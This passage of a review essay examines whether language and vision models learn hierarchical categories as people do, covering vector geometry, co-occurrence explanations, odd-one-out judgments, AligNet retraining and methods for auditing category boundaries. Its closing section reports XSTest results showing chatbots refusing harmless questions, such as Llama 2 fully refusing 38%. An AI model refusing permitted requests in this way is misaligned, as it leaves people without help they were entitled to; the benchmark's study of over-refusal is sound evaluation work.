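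They also measured the angle between each parent category's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The cosine was close to 0, as the theory predicts, but far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category. Shuffled vectors also produced cosines near 0. Park and colleagues attributed this to overlap in the data used for the estimates, since the words for mammals, for example, are a subset of the words for animals. When they drew a separate 70% sample for each category, the cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved away from 0 for the shuffled ones.

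*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted online, takes this worry much further. It applied Park and colleagues' own code to made-up categories, including one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "submarine". These categories also produced right angles and simplices, as did animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained output vectors. Words for joy and words for sadness came out at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

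The critique attributes the geometry to whitening and the number of dimensions, as a small case shows. If the model had as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the output vectors perpendicular, with length 1. Take the meaningless category {robin, chair}. Half the sum of the two vectors has a dot product of 1/2 with each member and 0 with every other word, and its squared length is 1/2, so it meets the definition exactly. The refinement from this category to "robin" alone is half of robin minus half of chair. Its dot product with the category vector is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so the two are perpendicular. Gemma has only 2,048 dimensions for its 256,000 words, so the result is not exact there, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

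This objection seems decisive against the evidence from simplices and from any right angle measured without a control, but it is much weaker against the evidence from held-out words. If a category were an arbitrary list, such as one containing both penguins and toasters, there would be no reason to expect a new member to line up with the old ones, and with shuffled vectors, it doesn't. So the output vectors carry information about WordNet's categories.

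### The hierarchy from word counts alone

Where that information comes from is a separate question, which Park and colleagues set aside. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, answer it with word statistics. Their starting point is word2vec, an older and much simpler method that gives each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it. Let R be how often two words occur together divided by how often they would if they were independent. The score for the pair is

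M = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1)

In the table above, "robin" appears with "flew" 7 times. If the two words were independent, the expected count would be 20 × 16 / 80 = 4, so R is 1.75 and M is 0.55. "Chair" never appears with "ate", so M for that pair is −2, the lowest possible value. Earlier work showed that word2vec-style training finds vectors whose products reproduce these scores as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

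Nava and Wyart then assume that two words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, counting steps up and down the tree. They checked this on English Wikipedia, counting words within 16 places of each other, and found that the average score falls off roughly as

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps. Take four words: bird and fish, which are both animals, and flower and tree, which are both plants. Bird and fish are two steps apart, through "animal", and score 0.17. Bird and tree are four steps apart, through "organism", and score 0.01. A word's score with itself is 1.97. The strength of a contrast is the total score that one word collects, counting words on its own side as positive and words on the other side as negative. For animals against plants, the bird collects 1.97 + 0.17 − 0.01 − 0.01, or about 2.11 before rounding. For bird against fish it collects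 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. Adding the words "animal" and "plant", each on its own side, raises the first figure to 2.63 and leaves the second unchanged.

The broadest division therefore produces the largest contrast in the finished vectors, and finer divisions produce smaller contrasts in order of depth. Nava and Wyart prove this for any tree that splits in two at every level, as long as the score is positive and falls with distance. Saxe and colleagues also found that broad contrasts are larger, but they started from lists of properties, whereas here the model is not given any properties. The proof covers the size of each contrast, not when it is learned during training.

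They drew trees of 15 words from WordNet, each branching in two at three successive levels, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. They then compared the strongest directions among the 15 real vectors with those in the theory. For both word2vec and Gemma's output vectors, the agreement was well above what they got from shuffled words. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants for trees of this size, but 144 had enough for trees of seven words. For most of those 144, the agreement was also higher than in a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree.

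In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the agreement was much weaker, though still better than chance. Nava and Wyart got these representations by giving the model a single word with no sentence around it, which may be an unfavourable test. They had also removed words with competing senses, such as "bat".

Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from the formula for f alone and applied Park and colleagues' procedure to them. The refinements came out close to perpendicular to their parents, but not exactly so, even with no noise in the data. Park and colleagues' theory attributes departures from a right angle to imperfections in what the model learned, whereas in Nava and Wyart's account the angle is inexact even without such imperfections, and no dedicated mechanism in the model is needed to produce it.

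Word counts are thus enough to produce the hierarchy in a simple system. Nava and Wyart conclude that usefulness does not drive the geometry in language models either, which is harder to accept. As they acknowledge, their mathematics covers word2vec, not the training of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. To predict text well, a transformer must reproduce co-occurrence, so both explanations imply similar output vectors and the comparison with Gemma cannot show which is correct.

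### The same word in different contexts

A language model has one fixed output vector per word, but its internal representation of a word changes with the sentence. Much of the recent work has shifted to these internal representations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method covers only the last layer and only things with single-token names. The method therefore cannot place Babe Ruth among the baseball players.

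Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how much context changes a model's representation of a word. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others about the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes and general knowledge. Subtracting a word's neutral representation from each of the others gives a displacement. Within a context, the displacements differed from word to word, and the single most important direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. If the context added the same vector to every word, the displacements would be identical.

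The displacements followed patterns, though. In the four models that Hu and colleagues examined closely, words with many near neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32), and the direction of movement varied less for concrete words. The patterns were also similar across models. Hu and colleagues could predict a test word's displacement in one model better than chance from how its displacement related to those of other words in another model. Across their 23 models, the arrangement of words at matching depths was much more similar between two language models than between a language model and word2vec, and the gap grew in later layers.

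Word co-occurrence explains only part of what the models share. Fixed vectors from word counts reproduce the broad arrangement of the output layer, but the models also share something those vectors lack, and scrambling the contexts removed much of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that a concept's relations to other concepts stay stable while its position keeps moving. They did not check whether a word ever moves far enough to change category, for instance whether "chicken" is nearer to "beef" in a recipe and to "sparrow" in a field guide.

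### Does the model use the geometry?

When Park and colleagues added the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal", the log-odds between plant words and animal words shifted by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal words and reptile words by −0.06. Each shift is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, so it is the same after any text and can be computed without running the model on a sentence. The result confirms that the estimated vectors have the intended inner products, but it does not show whether the earlier layers ever move a representation along the animal vector when the model answers a question about animals.

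Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing use. They studied scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, rather than categories, in the middle layers of Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion weights. They computed a direction for each of 32 scales by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. These directions were far from perpendicular. Three dimensions held over 45% of their variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger, compared with about 9% for 32 perpendicular directions. Something can be ugly and soft, so on Park and colleagues' definition a push towards "beautiful" should not change softness.

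Kozlowski and Boutyline added the direction for one scale to the representation of a word in the prompt, then had the model choose between the two ends of another scale. The answers shifted in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. They made the change 30% of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one, so later layers had to act on it, and the result doesn't just reflect the last layer's arithmetic. The effects were much smaller in the larger model, which has 70 billion weights, but so was the effect on the scale they were trying to change. This suggests that the larger model is less affected by such changes in general, not that its scales are more independent.

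Even this shows only that the model responds to a large change along a direction. The added vector was a third as long as the representation, and changes that large may be rare when a model processes ordinary text. A more direct test would be to ask the model whether a trout is an animal, remove the animal component from its representation partway through the computation, and check whether the answer changes more than it does after removing a random component of the same size. Neither Park and colleagues nor Nava and Wyart ran that test. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that it would also have to account for the component varying with context.

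## Do learned categories match the ones people use?

The tests in the last section measured language models against WordNet, where a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is because category membership is all or nothing. People don't treat their categories that way, so comparing a model with people requires records of people's answers to questions about category membership.

### Sorting words as people do

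Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with three classic sets of human answers, which they digitised. Two are from Eleanor Rosch's work. The 1973 set has 48 items in eight categories, and the 1975 set has 552 items in ten. The third is from McCloskey and Glucksberg, who found that people change their minds about category membership, and has 449 items in 18 categories. The three sets total 1,049 items. The paper reports 34 categories, although the three counts add up to 36. All three sets record how typical of its category people judged each item to be, and the third also records how sure they were that it belonged.

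A language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, and its layers then adjust that vector to the context. Shani and colleagues used both the fixed vectors and each layer's representations of the items in neutral sentences such as "This is a robin." If a model split an item into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. They then grouped the items with k-means, setting K to the number of human categories. K-means starts from K arbitrary centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

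The paper compares the two sortings using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much an item's group in one sorting reveals about its group in the other. Identical sortings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. The paper reports a score of roughly 0.55 between models and people. With ten large groups of equal size, a model would score about that if it put a little over three quarters of the items in the right group and scattered the rest at random among the wrong ones, so the score isn't the percentage of items in the right group.

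The paper's text puts the agreement for the fixed vectors at about 0.45, but no value in its table of individual models is above 0.29, and those for Llama-3.1-70B are all below 0.04. A neighbouring column contains negative numbers, although it reports a version of the score that cannot be negative. Some results also come from each model's best layer, chosen by comparing every layer with the human answers, which slightly overstates the agreement. It seems safe to conclude that the models' groups resemble the human ones more than would be expected by chance, but the degree of resemblance is much less certain.

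In English, larger models did not match human categories better. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights that learned by filling in missing words, often matched or beat models with tens of billions. Word splitting may be part of the reason, since BERT breaks an item into 1.65 pieces on average and Llama into 2.19. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 7B splits words as rarely as BERT and its fixed vectors do far worse. When Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did do better, perhaps because smaller ones had learned from too little text in those languages. Word2vec, which has no layers and gives a word the same vector in every sentence, scored about as high as the best layers of modern models. This fits Nava and Wyart's finding that the broad groups can be recovered from word counts alone.

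The researchers also followed one open model, OLMo-7B, through 57 checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), from about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens of text. Agreement with the human groups rose quickly at first and then slowly, with a lot of noise between neighbouring checkpoints. The layer with the highest agreement moved from the 28th towards the middle of the network. The early rise fits what Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts for broad categories, but nobody tracked finer categories alongside them, so the result doesn't show whether the broad ones came first.

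The human groups are an odd standard to compare a model against. The 1973 set lists bat under bird, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's set lists Band-Aid under clothing, because the psychologists wanted to know how people would rate such items. The comparison seems to count every item as a member of the category it is listed under. If so, a model that leaves bats out of the birds scores lower, even though most people would agree with it.

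### Better and worse examples

A model could group all the birds together and still treat a robin and a penguin as equally typical birds. To test this, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item's vector and the vector of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". They then checked whether the cosines ranked the items in the same order as people's typicality ratings. For the fixed vectors, 77 of the 99 correlations (33 models on three datasets) were below 0.2. The best results came from word2vec (0.35 to 0.44), CLIP's text encoder (0.28 to 0.53) and BERT-large (0.25 to 0.38).

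The results were no better in the layers where the groups best matched people's groups. BERT-large's results fell to between −0.12 and 0.15 there. Neural collapse also erases typicality in photograph classifiers, though the paper doesn't show that it does so in BERT.

Typicality ratings can be predicted, since Rosch and Mervis's counts of shared attributes matched them closely. The low correlations therefore reflect either the models or the way of measuring them, and the measurement has weaknesses. The vector for "bird" reflects how people use the word, including in sentences about feeders, flu and aeroplane engines, rather than an average of birds. The vector for "bat" has to represent both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. The captions to the paper's tables describe a different test, which compares each item with the centre of its group, and a rating scale on which higher numbers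 mean *less* typical. On that scale, a good match would produce a negative correlation, so word2vec's 0.44 would indicate a poor match unless the researchers had flipped the sign. Most of the correlations for large language models are near zero, which is weak on any of these readings.

### Do models compress more than people?

The paper's main claim is about efficiency. A person who remembers "a dog" instead of a particular brown Labrador has saved some memory and lost some detail, and Shani and colleagues argue that language models make this trade much more aggressively than people do. They give each grouping a cost:

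L = complexity + β × distortion

where β sets the relative importance of the two parts and equals 1 in the main comparison. Complexity is the amount of information that an item's group label gives about the item. For N items, with n items in a given group,

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) × the sum of n × log₂ n over all groups

Picking out one of eight items takes three yes-or-no questions, since log₂ 8 = 3. If the items form two groups of four, two questions remain once the group is known, so the complexity is 3 − (4 × 2 + 4 × 2)/8 = 1 bit. Eight groups of one item have a complexity of 3 bits, and a single group of eight has a complexity of 0. Complexity depends only on the sizes of the groups, so two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit whether they separate birds from furniture or mix them at random.

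Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its group, so it is low when the members of each group lie close together. On the three datasets, the models' k-means groups had a lower (better) total score than the human categories at most values of K. Shani and colleagues concluded that models are optimised for statistical compactness, whereas people accept some inefficiency for richer and more flexible concepts.

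Human categories are hard to score because they don't come with vectors. Rosch's data and McCloskey and Glucksberg's data record which items belong to each category and how typical they are, but not where the items sit in a space. The paper never states which vectors it used to score the human groupings. But its formula needs a vector for every item, and the only vectors in the study come from the models. So the researchers seem to have measured how compact people's categories are in the models' vector space, rather than in one based on human judgments.

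Suppose a model places eight items on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10. K-means with two groups splits them in the middle. Each group's squared distances from its average add up to 5, so the distortion is 10/8 = 1.25. Adding the complexity of 1 bit gives a total score of 2.25, where lower is better. Now suppose people group the items the same way, except that they swap the ones at 3 and 7. The complexity is still 1 bit, but the squared distances in each group now add up to 29, so the distortion is 58/8 = 7.25 and the total is 8.25. The human grouping's score is almost four times as high only because it differs from the model's. If the positions were based on people's own sense of similarity, so that the two swapped items changed places on the line, the two groupings would swap scores.

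This result is expected, because k-means searches for the grouping with the lowest distortion. For a given number of groups, no human grouping can have lower distortion than the one a perfect search would find. The complexity term can do little to offset this advantage. For ten groups, it is highest when they are all the same size, at log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so if Rosch's ten categories of 1975 are about equal in size, k-means can hardly do worse than people on that term. The paper's second measure, the entropy within each group, probably has the same problem, since it also reflects how spread out the vectors of a group's members are.

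The comparison therefore gives almost no support to the claim that models compress more than people. It does show that people's categories cut across the model's clusters, as the sorting test already had. The cost also doesn't seem to track a model's other abilities, since across 13 models it had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam (r = −0.20).

By contrast, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, treat human categories as efficient. They conclude that similar categories can emerge in language models through the same principle that makes human categories efficient. However, some leading models in their study settled on low-complexity solutions, which is closer to what Shani and colleagues claim. Whether human categories count as efficient depends on what a grouping is supposed to preserve. They do badly at preserving distances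 between a model's word vectors, but people have no reason to preserve those distances.

### Which of the three doesn't belong?

A test based on similarity judgments avoids this problem, because people report directly which things they find alike. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model picks which of three pictures belongs least with the others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, by two of the same researchers (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to surface features such as texture and background colour.

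A vision model can take an odd-one-out test with three pictures without understanding the question. The representations of each pair of pictures are multiplied entry by entry, and the products are added up. The pair with the highest total is the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. Suppose each representation has two entries, the first for a sandy background and the second for fur, and the fox is (2, 1), the starfish (2, 0) and the cat (0, 2). The totals are 4 for fox and starfish, 2 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat, so the model leaves out the cat. Softmax turns these totals into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the background entry were halved in every representation, the totals would be 1, 2 and 0, and the model would leave out the starfish, as people do.

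Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that models match people at some levels of a hierarchy and not at others, so they collected a new set of judgments called Levels. They drew the pictures from ImageNet, which has a great many dogs and birds, and first merged its classes into 717 broader ones so that those animals wouldn't dominate. There were three kinds of triplet:

- In class-boundary triplets, two pictures came from one category and the third from another.
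- In fine-grained triplets, all three came from the same category.
- In coarse-grained triplets, all three came from different categories, as with a lemon, a telephone box and a gazelle.

The final data came from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. Participants took about 2 seconds to judge a class-boundary triplet and just over 3 seconds to judge the others. To measure agreement, the researchers compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the others who judged the same triplet. The two matched 89% of the time for class boundaries, 66% for fine distinctions and 62% for coarse ones, compared with 33% for guessing.

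A model can score above this human figure because the researchers compared models with the majority answer of the whole group. If four people out of five pick the starfish, a model that picks it gets full marks, whereas the held-out people match the others only four times out of five. A score above the human figure means only that the model predicts the majority answer better than a single person does.

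The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model agreed with the majority, before and after the retraining described below.

| Model and how it originally trained | Coarse, before | Coarse, after | Fine, before | Fine, after | Boundary, before | Boundary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36 | 68 | 46 | 60 | 89 | 94 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35 | 69 | 41 | 60 | 94 | 94 |
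| CapPa, writing captions | 43 | 66 | 49 | 60 | 70 | 93 |
| SigLIP, matching pictures to captions | 47 | 68 | 53 | 61 | 82 | 94 |
| DINOv1, pictures without labels | 52 | 66 | 63 | 63 | 90 | 94 |
| DINOv2, pictures without labels | 57 | 69 | 58 | 62 | 90 | 93 |
| Agreement among people | 62 | | 66 | | 89 | |

Before retraining, most of the models were close to human agreement on class boundaries and well below it on coarse distinctions. The contrast was sharpest for ViT-L, the largest network trained on labels, which scored best at class boundaries, worst on both other kinds of triplet, and barely above guessing on coarse ones.

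Neural collapse would produce this profile, because it keeps categories apart but erases both the relations between them and the differences within them. The networks trained without labels weren't pushed towards collapse, and they kept more of both. Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't measure collapse, so this link is a conjecture. The class-boundary test also favours the label-trained networks, because it uses ImageNet pictures and they had learned ImageNet's categories.

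### Retraining a model on human judgments

As a remedy, Lampinen and Greff's team devised AligNet, which uses human judgments to build a teacher model that then supplies as many judgments as the other models need. The human judgments come from THINGS, the collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that Mehta and Bonner also used. THINGS covers only a few thousand pictures, and Lampinen and Greff explain that a large model trained directly on so few soon overfits them and forgets much of what it knew.

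First, the researchers trained a linear map on top of a large version of SigLIP, whose weights they left unchanged. The map takes a representation x to Wx + b, where W is a table of numbers and b a vector, so it can stretch, shrink and mix the entries of x, much like halving the weight of the background in the fox example. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling so that pictures with similar representations stayed close together. A statistical model of the THINGS data estimated how likely people were to choose each of the three pairs, and the teacher learned to reproduce those probabilities rather than one person's answer, including the cases where people were divided. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%, against a human figure of 67%.

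Next, the researchers used the teacher to compute representations of the 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures, and grouped these into broad clusters with k-means. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to compute the probability of each answer.

Finally, the other models, the students, were retrained on these triplets. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the three pairs and is zero when the two agree. Suppose the teacher gives fox and cat a probability of 0.8 and each of the other pairs 0.1. The student in the fox example, which gave fox and starfish 0.87, would have a loss of about 1.5, mostly because it gave fox and cat only 0.12. A second term penalised large changes to any weight from its starting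 value, so that the students would keep what they had already learned.

All the students ended with coarse scores of 66% to 69%, above the human figure, and the differences between them almost disappeared. Scores on fine distinctions improved less, and DINOv1's did not change. Most of the gain was therefore at the coarse level. The human data covered that level because THINGS triplets almost always show three different kinds of object.

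One comparison in the paper helps explain where the gains came from. When students copied the teacher without its human-trained map, ViT-B's coarse score rose from 36% to 56%, compared with 68% for the full method. So more than half of its gain came from copying a model that had learned from captions, and the rest came from the human judgments. DINOv2, which started at 57%, fell to 49% when it copied the unadjusted teacher.

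In the second comparison, the researchers fitted a separate linear map to THINGS for each model, without retraining the model. This raised SigLIP's coarse score from 47% to 68%, the same as full retraining did, but raised ViT-L's only from 35% to 42%. SigLIP must already have held the information needed to separate lemons from gazelles as people do, but with too little weight on it. In ViT-L, the broad relations came back only when all the weights could change. The final layers of this label-trained classifier seem to have discarded those relations or put them in a form that a linear map can't recover.

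The Levels pictures and the retraining triplets both came from ImageNet, but the retrained models also did better on judgments that other researchers had collected by different means. In one dataset, people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar things lay close together, and ViT-B's correlation with those arrangements rose from 0.06 to 0.75. For judgments within a single category, the models improved on animals and cars but not on fruit, furniture or vegetables. After retraining, the models were also more often unsure about the same triplets as people. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the spread of a model's probabilities and the time people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

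Retraining moved pictures from the same everyday category closer together and pictures from different superordinate categories further apart, in line with the human hierarchy. In ViT-B, lizards had been near some plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, and retraining moved them towards the other animals. A later section covers the problem of relying on such surface cues. Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases where models had a single labelled example of each class in a new dataset. On photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points.

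The study is less convincing about which labels make a model more human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories with networks trained on Ecoset, a collection with 565 categories designed to bring models closer to human perception. They report that the Ecoset networks matched people worse in most settings, and they suggest that having more categories helps. But in their own figures, which cover four network designs and three kinds of triplet, the Ecoset networks matched people better in six of the twelve comparisons. They did better in three of the four comparisons on coarse triplets, which agrees better with Mehta and Bonner's results for coarse labels.

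### Measuring vectors and asking for answers

All the scores so far come from vectors, whereas people's typicality ratings are answers to questions. Language models can answer such questions too, but Shani and colleagues did not ask any model for ratings. A model might still rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a bat, even if its vectors for "robin" and "bird" are no closer than those for "bat" and "bird", because its later layers can use knowledge that the cosine between two vectors doesn't capture.

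Muttenthaler and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemini models, which take in both text and pictures, to name the least similar of three pictures and then explain the choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the majority on 55% of coarse triplets, 59% of fine ones and 89% of class boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61%, 61% and 90%. The paper describes these models as especially weak on coarse judgments, which is fair compared with the retrained vision models. But a single person agrees with other people on coarse triplets almost exactly 61% of the time. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched people on coarse triplets, though the paper mentions no training on THINGS, and it was further behind them on fine ones.

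The two studies appear to conflict partly because they test broad categories differently. The language models got the broad categories roughly right but failed on the details, whereas the vision models separated narrow categories sharply but failed on the broad relations. Sorting words into birds, fruit and furniture requires the words in each group to be similar to one another, but the score does not depend on whether the birds are closer to the fruit or to the furniture. Coarse triplets test those relations between groups. The results agree better on what happens inside a category. The language models' vectors reflected typicality only faintly, and every vision model scored below human agreement on fine-grained triplets, even after retraining.

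These comparisons rely on a narrower group than the word "people" suggests. The participants in Levels were English speakers aged 18 to 50, recruited online, and their majority answer served as the standard even on triplets where they split three to two. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that similarity judgments may differ between individuals and cultures, that their models ignore context, and that people contradict themselves. They add that a perfect match with human judgments may not always be the right goal for a technical system.

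## How can a category's boundary be audited from the outside?

An audit is a planned check of what a category includes, excludes and depends on, against a stated standard. Many of the comparisons in the last section needed a network's internal vectors, which outsiders rarely get. A hospital that buys a mole classifier, or a regulator investigating a website's abuse filter, can usually only submit cases and read the answers, but that is enough for a useful audit. The auditor decides what the right answers are, tests cases close to the boundary, measures where the boundary lies, looks for groups of cases that the system tends to get wrong, and works out how strong a conclusion the sample supports.

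### Deciding what the right answers are

Without a written definition, nobody can tell a wrong answer from an unusual one. A definition of "abusive message", for example, has to specify whether the category includes a message that quotes an insult in order to complain about it. A good way to find such cases is to have several people label the same few hundred messages and look at where their labels differ.

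The percentage of matching labels makes agreement look better than it is when one answer is rare. Suppose two people label 100 messages, each calls 10 of them abusive, and their labels match on 90. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would still have matched on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

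Their agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed on only 5 of the 15 messages that at least one of them called abusive. An auditor who treated either person's labels as the truth would measure the filter against a standard that the other person often rejects.

Labels that come with a dataset need the same check. ImageNet's makers took category names from WordNet, used search engines to collect photographs for each name, and paid online workers to check that the photographs matched. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many errors to that last step. Workers saw one proposed label at a time and were told to ignore other objects in the picture. They also had to confirm labels such as the 24 breeds of terrier, which few non-experts can tell apart, so they were unlikely to notice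 when the search engine returned the wrong breed.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such mistakes without having people check every label. They used a trained network's probabilities to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. Five workers then looked at each flagged photograph and chose the original label, the network's label, both or neither. By this check, 2,916 of the labels were faulty, or about 6% of the whole set. That count may be too low because nobody checked the unflagged photographs. But it also includes 597 photographs for which most workers chose "both", so the original label was incomplete rather than wrong.

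In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled all 50,000 photographs with seven annotators they trained themselves. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Of the mislabelled photographs, 4,150 belong to a different ImageNet category and 1,886 (3.8% of all the photographs) show no ImageNet category at all. They also found that a third of the photographs show more than one ImageNet category. For example, a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of which are ImageNet categories.

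The team had expected to write the guidelines before applying them, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. They revised the definitions while labelling and added tags for toys and drawings, reflections, and objects that a viewer can identify only by reading some text. At first they asked for every visible object, but the result depended on how far each annotator zoomed in, so they switched to objects that stand out on first viewing. Earlier relabelling projects had estimated that between 11% and 21.6% of the photographs had several valid labels. These projects used the same photographs, so most of the spread must come from differences in their labelling standards.

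Better labels change the scores of some models much more than others. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that processes text and pictures, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91.3%. Part of any rise comes from the scoring, which now accepts any valid label. But on photographs that show a single category and had the wrong original label, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%. EVA-02 has probably learned some of the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues had similarly found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more faithfully than smaller ones. Auditing a network against the labels it trained on will therefore count copied errors as correct answers.

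Models can also help with the labelling. When GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators on a set of difficult photographs, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone, which fits this result, but they warn that a model's suggestions may influence the annotators. For an auditor, this risk is greatest when the model under audit, or a closely related one, makes the suggestions, because the reference labels then move towards the answers they are meant to check.

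### Categories that should not be there

Sometimes the category itself is at fault, rather than how people applied it. The full ImageNet has about 22,000 categories, of which 2,832 are kinds of people. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked 12 graduate students to flag any label that was offensive in itself or could offend if applied inappropriately, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. They asked for a yes or no instead of a rating, so that even mild doubt would exclude a label. The students flagged 1,593 labels. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 were offensive in any context and the other 1,155 only in some.

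Of the 1,239 labels that remained, Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 named something a picture can show. "Philanthropist" is not one of them, because a photograph doesn't show whether a person gives money away. Even if an audit found that a "philanthropist" classifier agreed closely with the labels, the result would be worthless, because the labels would record only what the annotators imagine philanthropists look like.

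ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed the rejected categories from the version on its website. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) surveyed 65 widely available models trained on the full dataset. Only one had used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models were newer than it. Most of the rest had used private copies or the 2011 release. The cleaned version also still contained 25,593 photographs from the removed categories under other labels, because many photographs had more than one. Its remaining 158 categories include "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relationship to someone outside the picture. Luccioni and Crawford object to assigning identities to people from photographs at all, and the "friend" category is hard to defend against that objection. An auditor needs to find out which version of a dataset a model trained on, because correcting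 the public copy does not change earlier models or private copies.

### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Once the standard is settled, the most informative test cases are those close to the boundary. Ordinary test cases often contain accidental clues to the right answer. In one dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does follow. A model can score well by noticing such words, because the training and test examples share this pattern.

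Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets as a remedy in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An expert makes a small change to an existing test case that alters the right answer but leaves the accidental clues in place. In a dataset about arguments, for instance, the claim that schools should require uniforms becomes the claim that they should ban them, so the same argument switches from "against" to "for". A contrast set is a group of such variants around one original. The simplest form is a contrast pair, two nearly identical inputs that belong on opposite sides of the boundary.

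Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right. A model that ignores the changed word gives both members of a pair the same answer. If the correct answers differ, it gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is 0. Consistency also falls as sets get larger. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four members of a set right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the sets and the accuracy on single cases.

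Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets and found that models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. They estimate that one person can write about 1,000 variants in a week for many datasets. They recommend that the dataset's designers write the variants without watching how any particular model responds, because otherwise the set will lean towards that model's weaknesses. This is good advice for comparing several models, but an auditor checking one system has less reason to follow it, provided that nobody reads the score as a typical error rate.

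The method can reveal a misplaced boundary but cannot confirm that a boundary is correct, because an expert can write only a few of the possible variants. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also applies to ordinary tests.

The requests that a chatbot refuses as dangerous form a category. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) audits its boundary with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones that closely resemble them. For example, a harmless question about killing a Python process has a harmful counterpart about killing a person. The harmless questions come in ten types of 25, including figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. Two of the researchers independently labeled each answer as a full answer, a full refusal or a mixture. They agreed on 94% to 98% of the answers, with kappa values of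 0.89 to 0.97, so these labels were much more reliable than those for the abusive messages above.

| Model (2023) | Harmless questions fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

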